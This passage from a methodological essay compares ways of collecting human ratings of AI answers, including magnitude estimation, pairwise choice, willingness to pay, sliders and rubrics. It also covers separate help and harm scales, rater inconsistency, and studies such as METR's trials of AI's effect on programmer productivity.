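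Birnbaum's formula would produce this pattern. Suppose the impressions are 1, 2 and 3 with one surround and 2, 3 and 4 with another, so the gap is always 1. If the number people give doubles with each step, they give 2, 4 and 8 with the first surround and 4, 8 and 16 with the second, and the gap grows from 2 to 8. Masin and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to errors people make when they multiply and divide in their heads, which they don't have to do when they state a ratio directly. Their case against the method assumes that the parallel curves are correct. If a surround multiplies brightness instead of adding to it, the curves should spread apart.

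### Sentences have no obvious zero

Bard, Robertson and Sorace brought magnitude estimation to linguistics in 1996. As the slides of *A standard scale of well-formedness* point out, linguists have no meter for acceptability, so they trusted that psychophysicists had validated the method. Developers who ask for ratings of AI answers are in much the same position.

Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, describe Sprouse's test of whether the method works for sentences. Participants can't adjust a sentence until it sounds twice as acceptable, as they can adjust a tone until it sounds twice as loud, so Sprouse adapted the techniques of Narens and the psychologist Duncan Luce. Commutativity did not hold, and Sprouse concluded that the participants could not compare sentences by ratio. This failure is more serious than those with tones, where "twice" stood for the same step at every level.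 Schütze and Sprouse suggest that people may treat the task as an ordinary rating scale with no upper limit.

A possible reason is that acceptability has no obvious zero. Darkness and silence are easy to imagine, but it is hard to say what a sentence with no acceptability would be. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, an analysis of about 20 experiments, argues that each participant has to invent a zero, which may hold only for that person and that reference sentence. When the experimenter repeated a study with a different reference sentence, the first results did not predict the second. This also casts doubt on whether the weights in Keller's law of acceptability would carry over from one experiment to another. Participants also tended to rate ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable, as if they were marking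 a boundary between good and bad sentences.

Suppose two raters see the same differences between three AI answers but imagine different zeros. One rates them 10, 20 and 30, and the other rates them 30, 40 and 50. The second answer is then twice as good as the first according to one rater, but only a third better according to the other. Geometric normalisation can't reconcile these ratings because it corrects for different units, not different zeros. Ratings of clarity and overall quality are prone to this problem. This is another reason to ask about faults such as awkwardness, which have a natural zero.

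### A check with four answers

A rating team can adapt these tests to finished texts, which raters can't adjust. In a small trial, the team looks for four answers to the same question, A, B, C and D, where raters call B about twice as clear as A, C about three times as clear as A, and D about three times as clear as B.

New raters then see the answers in pairs, in random order and mixed with pairs from other questions, so that they can't easily work out one reply from another. One group says how many times as clear the better answer is. Another group marks how much clearer it is, on a line from "no difference" to "a very large difference". The table shows the expected replies, with differences in arbitrary units.

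| Pair | Ratio, if the numbers can be taken literally | Difference, if people use two operations | Difference, if people use only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| B and D | 3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| C and D | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A and D | 6 | 5 | 2.6 |

Commutativity requires raters who confirm the first three ratios to also call D twice as clear as C. Multiplicativity requires them to call D six times as clear as A. The remaining columns show Birnbaum's test. If raters can judge both ratios and differences, the second group should judge the gap between C and D to be larger than the gap between A and C, even though the first group gives A and C the larger ratio.

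The team should repeat this with several questions, since one set of four answers may be unusual. It should also count how many raters answer above 6 and how many below 6 for A and D. If half say 4 and half say 9, the geometric mean is exactly 6, which hides the failure. To see how much the two groups' rankings would differ by chance, the team can split the ratio group in half and compare the halves' rankings.

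What the team can claim depends on the result:

- **Commutativity fails.** Only the order of the answers is safe. A rise from 100 to 200 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 200 to 400.
- **Commutativity holds but multiplicativity fails.** A doubling of the number means the same step anywhere on the scale, so the team can say that two improvements were equal or that one was larger. It can't say how large either was.
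- **Both hold, but the two groups rank the pairs alike.** The logarithms of the numbers can serve as an interval scale. The team can say that one improvement was twice as large as another, but not that one answer is twice as clear as another.
- **Both hold, and the rankings differ as the table predicts.** The raters do seem to judge ratios. "Twice as clear" still depends on *m* being close to 1, so it is safer to write that raters gave the answer twice the number.

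## Choosing between magnitude estimation and other rating methods

If a trial shows that only the order of the raters' numbers is reliable, the developer could have saved them some effort by asking them to pick the better answer. Asking how much better an answer is makes sense only if the size of an improvement affects a decision and raters can report that size with some accuracy.

### When an order is not enough

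When a developer compares two versions of an AI system, each version usually gives the better answer to some questions. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves, using only two prompts (the text a user types), that choices between answers to the same prompt can't always show which version is better overall.

Suppose version A corrects a factual error in an answer about history, version B improves the style of a cover letter, and the versions are otherwise identical. Raters prefer A on the first prompt and B on the second. The table shows how much two developers value each improvement, in arbitrary units.

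| Developer | Correcting the error | Improving the style | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a homework helper | 10 | 1 | A |
| Makes a writing tool | 1 | 3 | B |

Both developers' raters make the same two choices, so a procedure that uses only those choices has to pick the same version for both developers and will be wrong for one of them. Hiring more raters doesn't help, because they would make the same two choices. The problem doesn't come from disagreement between raters, since the theorem concerns a single developer's priorities.

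The theorem rules out a method that always succeeds, but it doesn't show how often choices mislead. Whitfill and Slocum tested this with pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred as a whole. A procedure that used only the labelers' choices favoured the preferred model in 83 percent of 401 cases, and one that used the sizes of the improvements did so in 90 percent. In the 48 cases where the two procedures disagreed, using sizes was right 92 percent of the time and using choices 33 percent.

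A developer could also get round the theorem without asking for numbers. The theorem assumes that raters only compare two answers to the same prompt, but they could also be asked which improvement matters more, the corrected fact or the better style. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that such rankings can, under reasonable assumptions, put the scores on an interval scale. This would suit raters who can tell which of two improvements is larger but not how large either is. The drawback is the number of questions, since 100 improvements form 4,950 pairs.

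### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to ask labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, which economists call willingness to pay. Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers, though they did not actually pay. To put the labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeler's amounts. The labelers said informally that the question took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better answer.

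One pair with a high value, 6.34, came from a question about common data structures. One answer was a full list and the other was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. A pair with a value of 0.13 had two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one slightly more formal and informative.

The question resembles magnitude estimation with the dollar as the reference item, but it asks about the difference between two answers instead of the quality of each. This is an advantage because raters who imagine different zeros for quality can still agree on a difference, and a difference has a natural zero, since an answer that is no better than another is worth no extra money. Even Birnbaum accepted that people seem able to judge ratios of differences.

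But using money doesn't remove the problem of how raters use numbers. Whitfill and Slocum argue that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, but raters may not use dollar amounts in that proportion. The amounts people state can also differ from what they would actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Dividing by the standard deviation removes only part of this bias, and as with magnitude estimates, it can erase real differences between raters. Labelers also don't live with the consequences of the answers they compare, such as taking a drug at the dose an answer recommends.

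Whitfill and Slocum then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, once on the choices alone and once on the amounts. On pairs unseen in training, the two versions favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.1 percent with choices, 51.6 percent with amounts). Weighting each pair by its stated value gave 52.8 and 56.7 percent. On pairs that differed only in style, training on amounts did worse, at 55.6 percent against 66.7. The amounts had shifted the training from style towards substance, as intended. The weighted result is weak support, because the weights were the same kind of judgement that one of the models had learned from. A more independent test was Arena-Hard, a benchmark of win rates against GPT-4, where the rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent.

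### What averaging does to ratings

Developers usually average the numbers that raters give. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) showed that averaging can reverse a rater's preference even if the steps of a five-point scale feel equal. This can happen, for example, when a rater's impressions run from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds each one up to the next whole number.

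| | Impressions | Average impression | Ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| System Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

The rater prefers X, but Y gets the higher average. This can happen only when the average impressions are less than one point apart, which is common when a new version is a small improvement on the old one. Raters who can give any number don't have to round, which is a reason to use magnitude estimation or a continuous slider instead of a five-point scale.

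Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's other argument, which extends a result in economics, also applies to magnitude estimation. They argue that averages over several raters reflect the group's preferences if all the raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and use the same two numbers for them. A single reference item fixes only one point, so raters who spread their numbers widely can still dominate the average. Including a known good answer and a known bad one comes closer to the requirement, but raters would also have to agree that no answer could be better than the good one or worse than the bad one. That is plausible for a translation, which can be simply correct, but not for a story, which can be excellent in too many ways.

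For such tasks they proposed comparing two systems directly instead of rating single texts. The rater reads five texts from each system and states, from 0 to 100, the chance that the first system is the better writer. In their experiment, 90 crowd workers judged stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, both with this method and on a five-point scale. Earlier research suggested five results, such as each larger model beating the next smaller one. The new method produced all five, and the five-point scale produced two. However, one of the five was that workers would have no preference between human stories and the largest model's, and the new method was counted as producing this result because it failed to detect a difference.

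Because the rater judges all five texts together, the method avoids the problem in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, at least for those five prompts. But as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede, it measures how sure people are of a preference, not how strong the preference is. A developer could learn that a new version is almost certainly better, but not whether it is worth three times the price.

### Inferring strength from response times

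People often choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times might indicate the size of an improvement without an extra question. Kaufmann and colleagues' method sorts each rater's choices from fastest to slowest, separately for each rater because some people read faster than others. It then trains a scoring model to score two answers further apart when the choice was fast.

In simulated data, where response times depended on preference strength by design, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons as standard training to reach the same performance. It did poorly with response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions in that study, which asked for reasons and for separate judgements of helpfulness and truthfulness, obscured the connection between response time and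 preference strength.

They also tried two other measures of preference strength on the same data. The workers labelled each preference as slight or clear, and using these labels raised the score on a benchmark for scoring models by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.414). Using agreement among the four workers who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement is a doubtful measure of the size of an improvement, since raters also agree about trivial ones. It may have helped mainly by giving less weight to preferences that were close to random. The weak result for the slight and clear labels is only weak evidence against magnitude estimation, since two labels can't distinguish a clear improvement from an enormous one.

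### Comparisons that included magnitude estimation

In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers rate ten popular paintings in three ways: with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by choosing the better painting in all 45 possible pairs. This produced 39,000 ratings. Each worker then rated how well each of the three rankings derived from their own answers reflected their taste, without knowing which method had produced which ranking.

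| Method | Average rating of the ranking, out of 5 | Workers who liked this ranking best |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes | 3.74 | 98 |
| Stars | 3.89 | 107 |
| Pairs | 4.30 | 243 |

Workers tended to favour the ranking from whichever method they had used last, but the ranking from pairs was the most popular in all six orders of presentation. Magnitude estimation also took the most time per question, and many workers said they found it hard to settle on a scale and remember their earlier numbers.

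The test measured only order, so it couldn't show any benefit of magnitudes beyond that. Pairs also had an advantage because 45 answers hold more information than ten. But it is harder to explain why workers liked the ranking from magnitudes slightly less than the one from stars. Magnitudes can separate all ten paintings, whereas with five classes a worker has to give some of them the same rating.

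A possible remedy is to show the items together, so that raters don't have to remember their numbers. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser did this in 2018 with rank-based magnitude estimation (RankME). *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports its use in a competition between systems that turned restaurant data into sentences. Crowd workers saw five systems' sentences for the same restaurant and scored them on a continuous scale. They did this 4,239 times for naturalness and 2,979 times for overall quality. The organisers then ranked the systems with TrueSkill, an algorithm that uses which system won each comparison, so the sizes of the scores no longer mattered. The competition therefore shows that side-by-side scoring can produce a usable ranking of 21 systems, but it provides little evidence about magnitudes.

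Another compromise is a slider from 0 to 100. In *Cheap IR Evaluation*, Roitero (2020) had crowd workers judge the same 4,269 news articles as in Maddalena and colleagues' study, with the same pay and nearly the same checks, but with a slider instead of free numbers. The slider workers agreed more with the official assessors and with one another than the magnitude workers had. This advantage held whether Roitero used one judgement per article or all ten. Slider scores also needed no normalisation.

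Workers using the slider favored round numbers, and 60 percent of their scores were multiples of ten. They also risked running out of values, for instance by giving one article 0 and then meeting a worse one. Workers repeated a 0 or 100 within a batch in 31 percent of the cases where they could have, but many of them probably meant to give the same score twice. Roitero's two estimates of how often the limits actually interfered were 9 and 15 percent. Most of the repeated scores were zeros because most of the articles were irrelevant. Answers from good AI systems would crowd together near 100, where the limit does more harm because developers usually want to tell the best answers apart.

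The two scales also disagreed about the spacing of the four relevance levels that earlier judges had used. With free numbers, the steps between levels grew larger towards the top, and with the slider they grew smaller. Roitero counts the slider's spacing in its favour because it fits how those judges had defined their levels. But Stevens found the same pattern in category ratings and attributed it to the categories. Agreement with earlier judges shows that the slider orders articles well, but not which spacing is right.

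The two methods differ little in speed. Workers using magnitude estimation were slower on the first article but had caught up by the sixth, except in their first batch.

### Recent comparisons on AI answers

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared four ways of rating eight short texts by GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral and Luminous Base. Five people used each method. GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last overall with all four methods, but the ranking of Llama 2 and Luminous Base differed between methods.

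| Method | Average session | Raters needed to compare the eight texts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no agreement with a statement | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Choosing the best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Choosing between two | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

The cost differences could be far off because Popp and colleagues calculated the number of raters from effects measured with only five people per method. All the texts also answered the same question. The session times are more reliable. Eight texts rated on ten criteria make 80 ratings, at about 20 seconds each, while 28 pairs judged on the same criteria make 280 choices, at about 13 seconds each. Each choice was quicker than a rating, but people had to make three and a half times as many.

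Pairwise comparison did much better in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, so they could check the lawyers' judgements against the intended order. On some tasks a lawyer scored three outputs with a rubric, a list of specific points that earn or lose marks. On others the lawyer chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs. The typical choice took 1.9 minutes and the typical rubric score 4.7. Because three outputs make only three pairs, comparing them took less time overall than scoring them.

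Choices matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2 percent of the time. When the lawyers' judgements on each task were pooled, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. The second gap looks much larger mainly because pooling magnifies a small edge. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task, and if each choice has a 0.669 probability of being right, the majority will be right more than nine times in ten.

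Length complicates the result, because the better outputs were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs so that the length difference was reversed, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about 66 percent of the pairwise choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. That would leave about 6 of the 17 percentage points, not far above the rubrics' 4. This comparison isn't fair, since the rubric scores may also depend partly on length, and a longer legal analysis may really be better. Still, pairwise choices may not favor concise answers, even when a developer wants them. The rubrics may also have covered qualities other than those the prompts varied. On about three quarters of the individual points, outputs of different levels got the same marks.

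If raters give numbers, the length of the scale seems to matter little. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They could use fractions, so the three scales could express the same judgements. The reliability of their average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. Their agreement with six AI judges varied more, at 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840. Li and colleagues recommend 0 to 5 for comparing people with AI judges, although 0 to 10 gave the highest agreement for open-ended answers to user questions.

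None of these three comparisons included magnitude estimation, so they can't show whether it would work better than a slider or a pairwise choice for rating AI answers. The closest substitute is Whitfill and Slocum's payment question, which they compared only with plain choices.

### Whether poor magnitudes are worse than none

In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues for giving up magnitudes when they are unreliable. Scores of 0.86 and 0.81 suggest a precision that may not exist, and scales drift over time. A win rate of 65 percent keeps its meaning despite these problems. It also measures how often the new system would beat the old one, which developers often want to know.

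Sood's evidence comes from AI judges. GPT-4.1-nano scored 480 answers, and Sood treated GPT-5's scores for the same answers as correct. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39, partly because GPT-4.1-nano gave 61 percent of the answers exactly 0.85. When it gave two answers different scores, though, it put them in the right order 74 percent of the time. Sood concludes that such judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality.

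The figures don't quite support this, because Sood got the comparisons by subtracting the same scores. With ties counted as half right, the order was right for 64 percent of pairs. If both judges' scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 would already imply

1/2 + arcsin(0.39) / π = 0.63,

or 63 percent of pairs in the right order. The comparisons therefore contain about as much information as the scores did. In a smaller test on answers to the same prompt, the judge was right in 22 of 26 untied cases, but 18 of those involved a system designed to be unhelpful. In the other eight it was right four times.

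A developer can always turn scores into a ranking afterwards, so collecting magnitudes does harm only if raters assign numbers less carefully than they would have made choices, or if the developer trusts the sizes of the numbers too much. The paintings showed that the first risk is real. The developer can check for the second with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a new version gives the better answer to 60 questions out of 100 and the worse answer to 40, and raters judge its typical loss to be five times as large as its typical win. The new version should replace the old one by win rate but not by total value, because 40 × 5 is more than 60 × 1. The losses outweigh the wins whenever a typical loss is more than 1.5 times as large as a typical win. Suppose also that the raters exaggerate, so that their numbers are the true sizes raised to the power *m*. The true ratio is then 5^(1/*m*). With *m*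 at 1.47, the average in Rule and Curtis's experiments, the ratio is 3.0, and with *m* at 2 it is 2.2. It falls to 1.5 only when *m* is about 4, so the raters' numbers could be badly distorted and still support the right decision.

If the raters had put a typical loss at 1.7 times a typical win, an *m* of 1.3 would be enough to reverse the conclusion, and the developer would do better to report only the win rate. Sood accepts, however, that win rates alone are not enough for weighing costs against benefits or setting safety thresholds.

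For most comparisons of two versions, a sensible default is to ask raters which answer is better and then by how much. The second question seems to add little time, and if the estimates of size turn out to be useless, the choices can still be used. The table shows when other methods fit better.

| Method | What it measures | Time per judgement | Known distortions | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
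| Five-point rating | Rough level of quality | About 20 seconds per criterion for short texts | Ceiling, unequal steps, rounding | Screening many answers |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | Finer level of quality between fixed ends | Within about 5 seconds of magnitude estimation | Round numbers, crowding at the ends | Ordering many answers of widely varying quality |
| Magnitude estimation | Ratios, if raters pass the tests for them | 78 seconds per news article | Differences in spread, influence of the batch, unclear zero | Single attributes with a natural zero and a wide range |
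| Choice between two | Order, and how often each one wins | 13 seconds per criterion for short texts, 1.9 minutes for legal work | Trivial but obvious improvements look large, longer answers may gain | Comparing two or three versions |
| Best and worst of four | Order | About 80 seconds per set | Forced choices, no sizes | Ordering a moderate number of short texts |
| Rubric | Which listed requirements an answer meets | 4.7 minutes for legal work | Misses unlisted qualities, many ties | Finding out why an answer falls short |
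| Willingness to pay | Size of an improvement | 6 to 10 percent longer than a choice | Number use, imaginary money | Versions that win on different questions |
| Stated chance that one system is better | Confidence in an overall preference | One question after reading five texts per system | No sizes, raters must understand probability | Stories and other open-ended writing |
| Response time | Possibly strength of preference | No extra time | Reading speed, difficulty, other questions on the page | A supplement, after a trial shows that it works |

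## Judging helpfulness

Developers often ask raters to score an answer's helpfulness with a single number. A single number suits brightness better than helpfulness because helpfulness combines several qualities, an answer can do harm, and raters may have no opinion until someone asks for one.

### When raters want different things

Suppose Rosa and Tom judge two answers against a reference item with a value of 100. They agree on how accurate and how brief each answer is, but Rosa gives accuracy three-quarters of the weight in her overall judgement, while Tom gives brevity three-quarters.

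| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, according to both | 120 | 80 |
| Brevity, according to both | 60 | 140 |
| Rosa's helpfulness rating | 105 | 95 |
| Tom's helpfulness rating | 75 | 125 |

No rescaling can reconcile these ratings. Dividing Tom's numbers by their geometric mean, or raising them to a power to correct their spread, leaves them in the same order, which is the opposite of Rosa's. The averages are 90 for answer 1 and 110 for answer 2, which is what someone who cared equally about both qualities would have given. If four out of five raters were like Rosa, the majority would prefer answer 1, but answer 2 would still have the higher average, 101 to 99.

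Raters may also understand "helpful" differently. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a critique of training AI on human ratings, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the word can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

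Real users do seem to differ in this way. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Accuracy mattered most overall, but users varied widely in how much they valued it. They also differed in their tastes for length and features such as tables. For 53 percent of users, the best model differed from the one that best suited the average user.

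Fradkin and colleagues then simulated a service that picks among ten models' answers. Simulated users preferred its pick to the best single model's answer 54 percent of the time when the service used only the prompt, and 65 percent when it also used information about their tastes. The simulated users came from the same statistical model that had estimated the tastes, so the benefit for real users could be smaller.

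*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found much less benefit. It used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models. People had stable differences in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long answers. Yet personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11. The two results are compatible because PRISM has a median of only six conversations per person, too few to estimate anyone's weights well, whereas the 65 percent assumed that the service knew each user's tastes exactly. When the service had to learn those tastes from 40 simulated choices, it achieved 58 percent of the extra benefit.

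Asking raters how much weight they give each quality helps only if the question is concrete. In PRISM, people's ratings of how much they valued qualities such as factuality or creativity did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their comments did. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, rewarded length less.

### Answers that do harm

Nothing looks dimmer than complete darkness, so zero and the positive numbers cover every possible brightness. But an answer that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can leave the user worse off than no answer. Here are invented ratings of three answers to a question about a medicine:

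| Answer | One positive scale | Help | Harm | Compared with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dull | 60 | 60 | 0 | +60 |
| Refuses to help | Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear and thorough, but with a dangerous dose | Near 0 | 120 | 200 | −80 |

On the single positive scale, the dangerous answer looks about the same as the refusal.

One remedy is to rate help and harm separately. Both have a natural zero and no obvious upper limit, so magnitude estimation suits them. The separate ratings also show that the dangerous answer would be the best of the three if someone corrected the dose. However, the developer must then decide how much help makes up for a given harm. The table's last column subtracts harm from help, which assumes that a unit of each matters equally. The ratings don't establish that, because raters judge help and harm against different reference items.

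The alternative is to ask raters how much better or worse off the user is with the answer than with no answer. This makes them weigh help against harm. The instructions need to define "no answer", since a user who doesn't get one might search the web, call a pharmacist or guess.

Signed ratings also need different scoring. Negative numbers have no logarithms, so geometric normalisation won't work. The developer can instead divide each rater's numbers by their average absolute value. Subtracting the rater's average would be a mistake, because it would move the zero point.

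The median is risky here too. If 95 answers score +10 each and five score −300 each, the median is +10, but the average is −5.5. The developer should report the average and the share of negative ratings.

Arena offers another kind of zero point. Visitors can vote that both answers are bad, which they did in 15 percent of the comparisons, and Fradkin and colleagues measured the value of every answer relative to this option. This zero point has the advantage of being based on users' choices, but it doesn't reliably separate harmful answers from harmless ones. A visitor may reject two answers that are useless but harmless, while another who doesn't know the correct dose may vote for an answer that gives a dangerous one.

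Raters can report only the harm they recognise, so for questions about medicine or law it is safer to have experts rate harm on its own scale. The signed question works for milder cases, such as an answer that wastes the user's time.

### Opinions made up on the spot

A person who looks at a grey disc has an impression of its brightness before choosing a number. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters of AI answers often have no opinion at that point, and form one from whatever they happen to notice. One PRISM participant gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the AI greeted them and offered help. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

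Ghafouri and colleagues see no basis for a real preference about a routine greeting. They think the neutral answer about Kanye West does raise real considerations, but that it could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. They found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 25 with the greeting and 14 with the Kanye West answer.

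They selected these cases for their large differences, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. PRISM participants also rated up to four models' answers side by side. The greeting may have scored 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones, which would be a context effect.

Their other evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to an AI were. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. For 18.6 percent of requests, removing the least consistent raters changed whether the majority judged the request harmful.

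Ghafouri and colleagues also write in their summary that this filtering moved average ratings by over 13 points, but in their detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of the link may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency may therefore remove people who draw distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve an AI trained on the ratings. The raters also judged how harmful requests were, which may be harder or easier than judging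 how helpful answers are.

A defender of ratings can reply that averages may predict choices even if individual opinions are unstable. Someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of settings has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. Averaging also reduces random shifts. If each rater's number typically varies by 20 points from day to day, the average of 100 independent raters typically varies by only 2. The PRISM predictions support this reply, since they improved more from better modelling of the whole group than from knowing the individual.

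But averaging can't remove a shift that affects everyone, such as one caused by the wording of the question. Averages therefore predict choices best when people choose under the same conditions in which the raters judged.

### What users achieve with the answers

The nearest equivalent of luminance for helpfulness is users' results, such as how quickly or how well they complete a task. Even perfectly predicting which answer people choose doesn't show that the answer helped them.

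*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, compared this with what people believed. METR measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

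The programmers' tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. They recorded their own working times, but most also recorded their screens, so the researchers could check the times.

Stevens's law can't describe an error like this. If the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it is above 1, raising it to any positive power leaves it above 1, so a slowdown should still feel like a slowdown. The programmers misjudged whether AI saved them time, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

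Some of them said AI made the work less tiring. That is a benefit, but it doesn't explain the error, because the researchers had asked about time.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the programmers most enthusiastic about AI refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

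In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The typical worker reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR had intended two of the questions to be nearly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably. One was about how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and the other was about the fraction of its value. People's ratios for their own benefit can therefore be as inconsistent as their ratios for tones.

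METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR (2026) separately estimated, from transcripts of seven staff members' work with a coding assistant, that it saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The author considers this an upper limit on the real benefit, because saving time on the tasks people give to AI doesn't raise their overall productivity by as much.

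METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a study design in which nobody has to work without AI. Participants all spent eight hours making the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Developers need this kind of comparison when they have a new version, and it doesn't require any ratings.

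### Other comparisons of belief and result

People other than programmers also overestimate how much time AI saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied simple tasks such as adding two numbers. People predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but others who did the tasks saved an average of 7.5 seconds. On the easiest tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People accurately predicted the time without AI but underestimated the time with it, much of which went on writing prompts. Experience didn't correct the mistake, as people who had just used AI were more likely to believe that it was faster.

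The results for mental effort were more favourable to AI. AI users rated their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, while people working alone rated theirs at 2.36. A developer who measures only time would miss this benefit.

The choice of outcome matters even more when people want to learn. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better while they had AI help but showed no reliable advantage once it was gone. They still rated their unassisted success more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Rated and actual success had a correlation of 0.41, so the ratings could help identify who had done well while still giving the wrong impression of what the AI had contributed.

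In other studies, ratings were closer to actual performance. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people who performed better also rated the AI as more helpful. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested a placebo by having people do a pointing task with AI support that didn't exist. They expected to do better with it, and most reported noticing the support and liked it. But after the task, they rated workload and usability no better than people without the placebo did.

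A person who has just finished a task with AI has not seen how the same task would have gone without it, whereas someone comparing the brightness of two discs can see both. Ratings of benefit are therefore weakest as evidence of how much the AI contributed, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

### What to ask instead of one number

In most studies, the developer should ask about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, and choose the weights before seeing the results. In Rosa and Tom's case, answer 1 wins only if accuracy gets more than two-thirds of the weight, so the developer only has to decide whether accuracy matters more than twice as much as brevity. That depends on the product. If the same version wins under every reasonable set of weights, the developer doesn't need to settle on one set.

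Raters will still disagree about some of the parts, and the developer has to decide which disagreements to keep. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest basing this decision on how subjective the task is. If raters count how often a name appears in a document and get different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake. But when they judge whether a remark is sexist, they draw on their own experience and beliefs, so a single average would hide real differences between them.

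Stricter instructions can make raters agree more but make their ratings less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence with rules so detailed that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A developer who wrote equally detailed rules for helpfulness could get consistent ratings that don't match what any user means by "helpful".

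The study should also have people rate a few answers again later in the session or on another day. It can leave out of the comparison any answers whose ratings vary a lot, like the greeting in PRISM.

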